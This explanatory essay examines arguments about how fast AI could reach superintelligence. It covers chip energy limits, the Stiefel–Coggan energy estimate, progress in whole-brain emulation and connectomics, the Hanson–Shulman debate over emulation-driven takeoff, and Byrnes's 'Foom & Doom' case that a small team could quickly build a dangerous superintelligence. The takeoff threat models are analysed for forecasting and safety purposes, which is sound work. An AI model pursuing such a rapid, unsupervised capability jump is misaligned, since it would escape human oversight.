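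Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that chips could lose far less energy, even with ordinary metal wires. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Because the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, chips lose (500/0.7)², or about half a million, times more energy in their wires than they have to. Tiny voltage converters beside each transistor could eliminate this excess, as could mechanical switches that respond to very low voltages. Researchers have demonstrated some of these devices in laboratories, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon and calls the improvement very hard but not impossible.

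Cannell may therefore be right about the next few years and wrong about the longer term. But his conclusion about takeoff also depends on energy efficiency being what holds AI back, and so far it mostly hasn't been. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a realistic figure for current chips, a machine doing 10^15 FLOP/s draws 1 kilowatt, 50 times as much as a brain. The electricity would still cost under $900 a year, far less than a human worker's salary. A company can buy more power, whereas evolution had to fit the brain inside a body that found its own food. Better software can also get more out of the same chips. Cannell argues that the brain's software is efficient too, but he describes that argument as softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware.

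### The claim that superintelligence needs too much energy

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan go further than Cannell and argue that energy rules out superintelligence on present hardware altogether. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate its power as

*E*_ASI = *E*_brain × *f* × *G* × *s*

The calculation takes *E*_brain, the power of one brain, as 12 watts, and *f*, how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same work, as 2.7 × 10^13. It sets *G*, the number of people the machine has to match, at all 8 billion, and *s*, the factor by which it has to surpass them, at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Multiplying the four gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Surpassing one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times that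 capacity.

The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts and took over 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, then multiply by 30,000 to correct for the slowness. They write that 2.7 gigawatts is 9 × 10^8 times 12 watts, when it is 2.3 × 10^8 times, but a factor of four hardly matters here. An earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, used a slowdown of 300,000 and asked the machine to match only 8 million people, and its main result was a hundred times lower.

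IBM once simulated a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cortex, in much less detail than Blue Brain. *AHaH Computing* estimates that a version the size of a human cortex, running in real time, would draw about 7 gigawatts, roughly 1/12,000 of the speed-corrected Blue Brain figure. Both figures measure the power needed to imitate neurons on hardware poorly suited to the task, which is different from the power needed to think. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would make the calculator look impossibly efficient in the same way.

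Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computing as the brain does, including whatever happens inside each neuron, and that clever programs can't reduce that amount. LLMs are strong evidence against this, since they already do much skilled work for a few joules per token or less. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited domains such as writing. It was fair to call those domains narrow in 2023, but it is less fair now that the same models also write large programs and prove theorems.

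The equation is still useful with better inputs. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and a computer needs 1 kilowatt to match it, *f* is about 83.

| *f* | People to match (*G*) | Power needed, with *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^13 (Stiefel and Coggan) | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| 2.7 × 10^13 (Stiefel and Coggan) | 1 | 9.7 × 10^14 watts |
| 83 | 1 | 3 kilowatts |
| 83 | 9 million, about the number of full-time researchers in the world | 27 gigawatts |
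| 83 | 8 billion | 24 terawatts |

The machine population in the fourth row would transform science, and it would draw 27 gigawatts, less than the 30 gigawatts that the world's 20 million AI chips would draw at 1.5 kilowatts each. The last row is well beyond the world's electricity supply, which averages about 3.5 terawatts, so electricity does limit any attempt to outcompute all of humanity with today's chips. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, every figure calculated with *f* = 83 rises a hundredfold, and even matching the world's researchers would take most of the world's electricity.

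The equation also treats *f* as fixed. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, even the 800-fold gap in Stiefel and Coggan's single-person case would close in

log 800 / log 1.4 ≈ 20 years

without any help from AI or from better software. If software also reduced the computation needed threefold each year, as Alexander found for recent AI, it would take about five. Stiefel and Coggan do allow for "radical engineering advances", and suggest computers made of organic molecules as one possibility. But ordinary improvement, continued for long enough, would be sufficient in that case, and AI that could do engineering would probably speed it up.

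Energy is a more convincing limit on an intelligence explosion driven only by adding chips, because each doubling would need twice the power. Seven doublings from 30 gigawatts would exceed all the electricity the world now generates, and power stations take years to build, however capable their designers are. Growth from better algorithms or more efficient chips isn't subject to that limit, at least until the improvements run out.

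## Whole-brain emulation

Chalmers's first argument for human-level AI was that a good enough simulation of a brain would behave intelligently. Whole-brain emulation is a plan to build such a simulation by scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and turning the scan into a computer model. The model should think as that person did, with the same memories and skills.

Not every computer model of a brain is an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the field's standard roadmap, draw the line mathematically. Let *x* be the state of a brain, *I* its input and *O* its output:

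*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation gives roughly the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. An emulation also changes state by the same rule as the brain, so their internal states correspond. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would follow the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave as the original might have.

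*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an LLM trained on someone's diary. The LLM might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or find that it had forgotten.

### Copying without understanding

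The 2008 roadmap lists three requirements. A scanner has to record the whole brain at a resolution of about 5 nanometres, fine enough to show its synapses and thinnest fibres. Software has to turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding its synapses and estimating how each one works. A computer then has to store and run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a team could copy a brain without a theory of how the whole brain thinks, as long as it knew all the parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. They add that the team would still need some understanding of the brain to know which details to record and to test whether the copy works.

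The plan also assumes that detail below some level doesn't matter. Engineers can predict what a program will do without tracking the electrons in the chip, but they can't predict turbulent water without tracking its small eddies. If brains are like turbulent water, a model of neurons and synapses will never be an emulation. Most of the experts who met in Oxford in 2007 to discuss the roadmap thought the right level was somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

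The roadmap distinguishes an emulation with generic human abilities from one of a specific individual. The difference matters for a singularity because only a copy of a trained researcher could start work at once. A generic copy might know no more than a baby, and even at ten times human speed it would need two and a half years to complete twenty-five years of upbringing and education.

### Maps of brains

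A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct errors in the tracing.

The FlyWire project finished the first map of a whole adult fruit-fly brain, which Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024 as *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The map covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google Research announced a larger map in *A connectomics milestone*, covering a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that connects it to the body.

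| Brain | What researchers have mapped at the level of synapses |
|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | The whole nervous system of 302 neurons, several times |
| Fruit fly | Whole brains, and one complete male nervous system |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, under a ten-thousandth of 1% of the brain |

The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare wiring with activity in the same cells. In the human sample, experts have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

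The cost of mapping the connections in a brain is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected a map of a mouse brain to need $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Max Schons estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that about $100 million and five years would now be enough to make the whole map. One reason for the fall in cost is a gel that swells brain tissue to about twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. A human brain would still be far harder to map because it has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

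### A working model of the fly brain

The best evidence that a wiring map can be turned into a useful model comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They gave all 127,400 neurons in a version of the FlyWire map the same simple behaviour. The voltage *v* of each neuron drifts towards its resting level *V*₀ unless input *g* pushes it away:

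d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

Here *T* is 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes *g* in each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The change is positive or negative depending on which chemical the sender probably releases. A neuron fires when *v* has risen by 7 millivolts. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make a resting neuron fire. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and took everything else from the map or earlier experiments.

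Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, as it does in real flies. When the connection strengths were shuffled at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring. Researchers had thought that a little-studied group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this.

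Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right, but this figure overstates the model's predictive ability. Most of the tests came from a screen of 106 cell types, in which the team activated each type and watched whether the proboscis moved. It moved for only 14 of them, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87% of the time. The model was right for 95% of the types, and it correctly predicted movement for 10 of the 14. Its accuracy on the tests outside this screen was 84%.

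The model can't reproduce a circuit that works by releasing other neurons from constant inhibition, because its neurons are silent until something excites them. It also failed on a neuron that seems to act through neuropeptides, chemicals that can spread beyond the synapse.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body and released a video of the fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and eating. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly a "real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The announcement describes no test of the moving fly that would produce such a figure. The figure appears to be the 91% that Shiu and colleagues reported for predictions about neurons and the proboscis in a model with no body.

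Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, is more careful. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, rather than the brain model, move the legs. The model signals when to turn, speed up or groom through a handful of output neurons, compared with over 1,000 in a real fly. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron in that handful affects the body. The virtual fly's visual system runs but has little effect on its behavior, and the fly can't form long-term memories.

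Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking is little evidence of a faithful brain emulation. They connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. They assigned signals from the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly because the trained network had done all the learning.

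Whether Eon's simulated fly stops to eat or groom depends on circuits that Philip Shiu and colleagues had tested against real flies. In effect, a partly tested brain model chooses among a few ready-made behaviours. Running the same body with shuffled wiring would show how much the real wiring adds. Shiu, who now works at Eon, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "embodied model".

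### What the wiring leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is the hardest case for supporters of emulation. John White and colleagues published its neural wiring in 1986. Forty years later, there is "still no convincing digital worm", according to critics quoted in Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The best models crawl realistically but don't learn.

Part of the explanation is that the worm's map shows where synapses are but not what they do. Electron microscopes can't show which receptors a synapse has, though they do show its size, which is a rough guide to its strength. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so modellers also need to know how each one responds to small changes in voltage. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because neurons also signal to distant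 cells by releasing neuropeptides.

Chemicals called neuromodulators change how neurons respond, which can give one circuit several functions. Eve Marder and others have studied a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Its wiring stays the same, but different neuromodulators make it produce different rhythms. A wiring map alone is therefore not enough to predict the rhythm. Zanichelli and colleagues note that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators.

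Plasticity is harder still, because a map shows the synapses at one moment, not the rules by which they change. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse before and after a week of learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that long-term learning depends on genes, hormones and sleep, which simple plasticity rules leave out. A copy with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then drift away from the original. A copy with no plasticity couldn't remember an experiment from the day before. It would resemble an LLM with frozen weights, but without having read nearly as much.

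The worm's history shows that a finished map can leave most of the work undone. Forty years haven't been enough to emulate its 302 neurons, so a scan of a human brain won't quickly lead to a working emulation of a person. But the slow progress doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, and researchers have only recently been able to record about half of the worm's neurons at once.

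### Simulations as large as a brain

Computing power is the requirement closest to being met. In 2025 researchers used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. A team at Fudan University in China had already simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, running 120 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores.

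These are loose simulations. Feng and colleagues used MRI scans to estimate how strongly each small region connects to the others, then assigned random strengths to individual synapses. Because the synapses never change, the program can save memory by regenerating them from a random seed whenever they are needed. This would be impossible with a real person's synapses, because each one has its own history. The simulation produced firing patterns that looked healthy or epileptic, depending on the settings. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes Thomas Nowotny, who has built large brain simulations, as saying that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

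### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

If emulation worked, a company could copy a trained AI researcher. For example, 1,000 copies of one excellent engineer, running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of work in one calendar year. They would need no salaries, and the company could restart them from a rested state every morning.

Their output would be much less than 10,000 times the original's. Experiments outside the computer don't speed up. If a person's project spends a share *q* of its time waiting for them, someone who thinks *s* times as fast finishes it in this fraction of the original time:

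*q* + (1 − *q*)/*s*

When *q* is 0.2 and *s* is 10, this comes to 0.28, so the project goes 3.6 times as fast instead of 10 times. Even an infinitely fast thinker would make it only five times as fast.

Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, because they share the same training, habits and blind spots. If output grew with the square root of their number, 1,000 copies would produce about 32 times as much as one. With the gain in speed, they would produce about 110 times the original engineer's output. Copies of a mathematician who needs no experiments and has many separate problems to work on would come closer to 10,000 times the original's output. In AI research, however, the experiments are training runs, which need the same chips as the copies do.

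*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one fairly detailed emulation would need between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s to run at human speed. A thousand copies running at ten times that speed might need 45 to 150 million H100s, at least twice the world's supply of AI chips. With Carlsmith's central estimate of the compute required and one byte of memory per synapse, a little over a million H100s would be enough, most of them needed for their memory.

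### Hanson and Shulman on takeoff

Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman argued in 2008, on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, about what would happen next. Hanson thinks emulations would transform the economy without putting any one group in charge of it. World output took about a thousand years to double in the farming era and takes about fifteen in the industrial era. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he suggests that an economy of emulations might double every month or so. At that rate, the economy would become about 4,000 times larger in a year, so the change would be gradual only in the sense that growth would spread through many competing firms.

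Hanson gave several reasons to expect competition. Dozens of teams would try once emulation looked affordable, and the winner would probably be no more than a year ahead. The first copies would cost more than human workers. The leading team could quickly cut costs, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, but further savings would soon become hard to find. It would also need suppliers, customers and regulators, and its secrets would leak.

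Shulman replied that Hanson had overlooked that emulations could look for those savings themselves. The leading team could scan its best engineers and set the copies to work on reducing the computing power that emulation needs. If the team's computers could run ten copies at first, a hundredfold saving would let them run 1,000, or 100 at ten times the speed, and these could search for the next saving. A one-year lead would then amount to ten or more years of work by the best people in the field. In a 2010 paper, Shulman added that copies of one person might share goals closely enough to act as a single "superorganism", with few of the quarrels and leaks that slow down human organisations.

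Hanson accepts part of this. In *The Age of Em*, he expects copies of the same person to trust one another and work in clans, with most emulations descending from fewer than a thousand people. But he expects many clans to compete, and he still thinks innovation comes mostly from many small improvements spread across the economy.

How sudden the change is will depend largely on which of the three requirements is met last. In another paper from 2010, Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that if computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and everyone will see the change coming. If knowledge of how to model neurons comes last, there may be a large hardware overhang by then. At present the modelling is furthest behind, which supports Shulman's view. However, if an emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, the first ones will be scarce anyway, and a hard takeoff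 will depend on finding Shulman's savings early.

### Whether emulation will come before AGI

Even optimists in the field expect human emulation to take a long time. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Schons expects a human one "in the next few decades". Nobody is building the roughly 16,000 microscopes that the LessWrong post estimates it would take to scan a human brain in one year.

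AGI will probably be built by another route before anyone emulates a human brain. AI systems already write large programs and prove theorems, while no one has yet emulated any animal. AI also attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and each better model earns money that helps fund the next, whereas a half-finished emulation of a person earns nothing. Emulation could still come first if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped AI development for decades while brain scanning continued.

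AGI might then make emulation possible by tracing neurons and designing experiments far faster than people can. The LessWrong post estimates that this would still take about a year or more, because preparing tissue takes weeks even when an AGI plans the work, and a careful team would emulate mouse brains before human ones. By that time, other AI systems would already be doing the research that the emulated engineers were meant to do.

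Emulation research could also make it possible to build AGI without copying anybody's brain. To build a copy that learns, scientists would have to discover the rules by which synapses change, and engineers might then use those rules in systems of their own design.

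## The argument that understanding the cortex would bring sudden superintelligence

Finding out how the cortex learns could matter more than emulating a particular person's brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that whoever worked this out could build a superintelligence with a small team and a few chips, while few people had noticed the method. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in machine intelligence. Byrnes says most people who work on AI safety consider this scenario extremely unlikely. He hopes nobody finds the method soon, because he expects the resulting machines to be very dangerous.

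### The steps of the argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across the whole sheet, and it accounts for most of human intelligence.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome.
3. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet a single human brain design has invented farming, science and rockets without further modification.
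4. LLMs lack this algorithm, and more training won't give it to them.
5. Somebody will eventually find it, "probably 5–25 years" from 2025.
6. A machine using it will need very little computing power, about one gaming GPU (a graphics chip for video games), even for training.
7. Once the method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research.
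8. The method will therefore go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in 0 to 2 years.

Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. It wouldn't know everything at the start. For example, it might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, then spend a day reading and experimenting and end up knowing more than any human expert.

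Byrnes contrasts this with two other views of how AI will learn a new job, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to adapt AI to each job. Many researchers who work on LLMs expect AI systems to do that work instead. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it. Eight billion people share roughly the same brain design, and a person who wants to become an industrial designer can learn how. Someone given a new remote-controlled robot gets better at using it within hours, without anyone having to redesign the human brain.

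### Takeoff without self-improvement

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines, over and over. Byrnes's argument doesn't. He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to produce a fast takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI systems doing research will raise optimisation power even faster. Byrnes expects 30 person-years of work to cross a gap that takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but they would need about 67,000 years for each million, so a fast takeoff in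 *AI 2027* depends on AI doing most of the work.

Byrnes expects self-improvement to occur, but too late to make much difference. Yudkowsky has long stressed that AI will be better than people at AI research. Byrnes replies that an AI that good at research would get its skill from a general ability that also worked in every other field, so the important change would already have happened. A large group of tireless, sped-up geniuses could certainly improve its own algorithms, but it would amount to a superintelligence even if it didn't.

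Diminishing returns to research, the main threat to Good's argument, are therefore less of a problem for Byrnes. His argument requires only that returns not diminish during one short stretch of progress. But it also relies on several claims about the brain that Good did not need.

### How uniform the cortex is

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex runs the same basic procedure, and that a region becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to. The best-known support comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see. In people who have been blind since early childhood,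 the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

But the cortex isn't the same everywhere. Korbinian Brodmann divided it into about 50 areas in 1909 by looking at its cells under a microscope. The motor cortex almost lacks the layer that receives most of the input in sensory areas. In monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, have over ten times as many spines as those in the primary visual cortex. The ferrets' rewired cortex also had a less orderly map of angles than a normal visual cortex.

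Byrnes calls the cortex only "more-or-less" uniform, and elsewhere he allows that regions may differ in their settings and connections. An artificial network can likewise use one learning rule throughout while its layers differ in size. This is a fair reply, but finding good settings can take a lot of work. Ten settings with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations for a single region. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search, and a team that knew the basic algorithm might still spend a long time getting it to work.

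He also argues that even if the cortex consists of many different algorithms, the whole brain still has to develop from a genome of under a gigabyte. That limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be hard to find.

### What the rest of the brain contributes

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who has built models of the basal ganglia, structures below the cortex that help select actions, suspects that Byrnes is wrong to look in the cortex for what AI still lacks. In the commenter's view, the cortex seems to build a model of the world by prediction, roughly as an LLM does, but LLMs lack anything like the structures below it. AGI might therefore be an LLM with some additions.

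Byrnes accepts that the cortex depends on other structures, including the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. But he thinks engineers already know the useful techniques those structures use. One is temporal-difference learning, which AI developers have used for decades. If adding it to an LLM were enough for AGI, he would expect someone to have built AGI that way already.

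Another commenter suggests that engineers may already have found the cortical algorithm without recognising it. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several network designs that differ from the transformer now perform about as well as it does, possibly because they have all converged on the same underlying method. A third commenter points out that the similar performance might also reflect a shared limitation, since developers train them all in much the same way.

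Byrnes has a test for any theory of the cortex. If the theory were correct and complete, a simulation based on it could see, talk, control a body, invent new sciences and run a company. The dozens of theories about what the six layers do contradict one another, and they have produced only toy simulations. This shows that neuroscientists haven't explained the cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex works very differently from the methods engineers use. Transformers also fail parts of the test, and nobody knows whether the cause is their learning algorithm or what they learn from.

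### Chimpanzees and humans

The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. Their DNA differs at about 35 million single letters, most of which probably have no effect. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and appears to follow the same general plan. Yet human technology has taken people to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites.

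Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that improvements to brains yield large returns. Evolution made a modest change to an existing design and got an enormous increase in power, without needing exponentially more time for each gain. If AI is similar, a small improvement to a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee could make it more intelligent than humans.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, disputed this in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees were selected for survival and reproduction in a forest, not for science or technology, and that humans' advantage over them is much smaller at the tasks they were selected for. Simple changes that greatly improved an ape's ability to build on others' inventions could therefore go unused for millions of years, then bring a sudden gain once selection began to favour them. AI companies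 constantly look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss a large gain that is easy to achieve.

Experiments suggest that learning from others is a large part of the difference. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. History also suggests that brains alone weren't enough. People with roughly modern anatomy have existed for about 300,000 years and have farmed for only about 12,000, so for 96% of that time they had the brain design that Byrnes credits with farming but did not farm.

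If culture explains the difference, the comparison is weaker evidence for a powerful algorithm in each brain. Takeoff could still be fast, because an AI that could learn from culture as people do would have the results of those 300,000 years available from the start.

Size is another possible explanation. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's counts suggest that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that even a rat's brain may contain all the basic insights. Evolving a larger brain required extra blood vessels and protection against brain cancer, whereas a researcher could enlarge an artificial version by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

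This would help Byrnes explain why the method could look irrelevant until shortly before it became dangerous. An artificial chimpanzee would be a major scientific achievement, but it couldn't write a program or answer an email. LLMs already do both, so few people outside the field would pay attention to it. Christiano's point would still apply once someone started developing the method for useful work. Byrnes could answer that companies have spent years making the easy improvements to LLMs, while nobody has yet made them to a brain-like learner.

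### Why nobody has found the algorithm

One would expect somebody to have found a much better method by now if one existed, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they became possible, but gives some exceptions. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for a surprisingly long time. Baseball players did not adopt the "torpedo" bat, which has more wood where the ball usually hits, until 2025. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a fairly simple framework.

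Causal inference is a better comparison than wheels or bats, because able people worked on it for a long time and the answer still looked simple afterwards. Wheels and bats are weak comparisons because hardly anyone was looking for them. Nuclear chain reactions required advances in physics, and Byrnes suggests that a brain-like method may similarly require some understanding that nobody has yet.

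His main answer is that the cortex itself proves there is something left to find. The cortex does prove that some learner can do what people do after learning from much less text than an LLM. The dispute is about how different that learner is from an LLM.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes expects training a brain-like AGI to take a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. Based on GPT-4, which was trained mostly in that year, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over the billion seconds of a young adult's life, it is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100s and to finish a training run, from a random start to adult level, in a couple of weeks.

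The table shows how much depends on the brain's rate of computation. It assumes that the machine needs a human lifetime of computation and that each chip runs at its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Time on ten H100s | H100s needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 12 days | 8 |
| 10^15 | 3 years | 800 |
| 10^17 | 320 years | 80,000 |

If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the training run would need too much hardware to fit in a basement, but many companies and universities could still afford it. At the top of his range, only the largest AI companies could. Byrnes's estimate also works only if most of the detail in the brain's synapses is unnecessary, because a gaming GPU holds a few tens of gigabytes, thousands of times less than it would take to store one byte per synapse.

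Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, raises a different problem in a comment on the post. The first working version of a new method is rarely the most efficient. He expects that over a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a cruder system that can already automate much of AI research. People would then have warning of superintelligence even if Byrnes is right about how little computing the finished method needs.

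### Thirty person-years

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work needed to get from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence. He thinks developing the method to the point of those first results could be very hard.

His reason is that LLMs learn mainly by imitation. Predicting human text gives them many human abilities early on, but makes it hard to go beyond what people know. A brain-like learner doesn't start with those abilities and has to build up its understanding by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it can do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it must already have nearly everything a superintelligence needs. Developers could then give it more neurons, more speed and more curiosity, and let copies merge what they learn. He doesn't rule out a single training run passing through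 the whole range within a week.

Greenblatt looked at how fast programs that learned Go by self-play passed through the human range. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best player in the world at hour 15 to better than the best at hour 40, by which time it had used slightly under three times as much computation. He measures skill in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a population varies, and estimates that a tenfold increase in computation raised the programs' skill by two to four standard deviations. A skilled amateur is about 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a program far beyond any human is about 7.5 above. He concludes that going from skilled amateur to far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about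 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts, and at that rate the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

Whether these factors would delay a takeoff depends on how many chips the first skilled brain-like AI needs. If ten H100s can train it, a 300-fold increase takes 3,000 chips, which a company can rent the same day. If it already uses 100,000 chips, the same increase would take 30 million, more than the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. So Byrnes's estimate for research depends partly on his estimate for computing, though he presents them separately.

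Another commenter draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Natural selection proceeds by small steps, each of which must be useful when it appears. The brain's algorithm should therefore contain many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, and researchers might need years to find each one. With half of them, they might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one that worked like an unskilled person. The commenter admits that one innovation could still be worth more than all the others combined.

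Byrnes answers that a half-finished version may well exist for a long time but won't look impressive. People also needn't find the parts in the order those parts evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that moves until the last piece is in place, even though steam engines developed through a long series of cruder working ones. This makes a sudden jump possible, but it doesn't explain why the last missing part should come just before the method becomes useful rather than somewhere between useful and superhuman.

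### Mixing the new method with LLMs

Greenblatt expects developers to combine an early, weak version of a brain-like learner with LLMs, or to train it on huge amounts of human writing, because that would make it useful sooner. Such a machine could learn from trillions of words, even though people don't. Progress would then look like a continuation of the LLM trend, perhaps a steeper one.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. An LLM that sees certain words in a certain context during training becomes more likely to produce them in that context. But if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she tries to find out what he means instead of repeating it. A module in her brain that made her repeat it would probably hinder her learning. Byrnes accepts that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but he doesn't count that as imitation.

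Greenblatt replies that the label doesn't matter as long as human data helps. Developers would only need some way to use the data, not necessarily the way LLMs use it. This seems right, since human experts learn from textbooks, and a machine that could read every textbook would presumably benefit from doing so. Byrnes's example shows that an LLM's training objective might be a poor fit for a brain-like learner, but such a learner could still use human data in many other ways.

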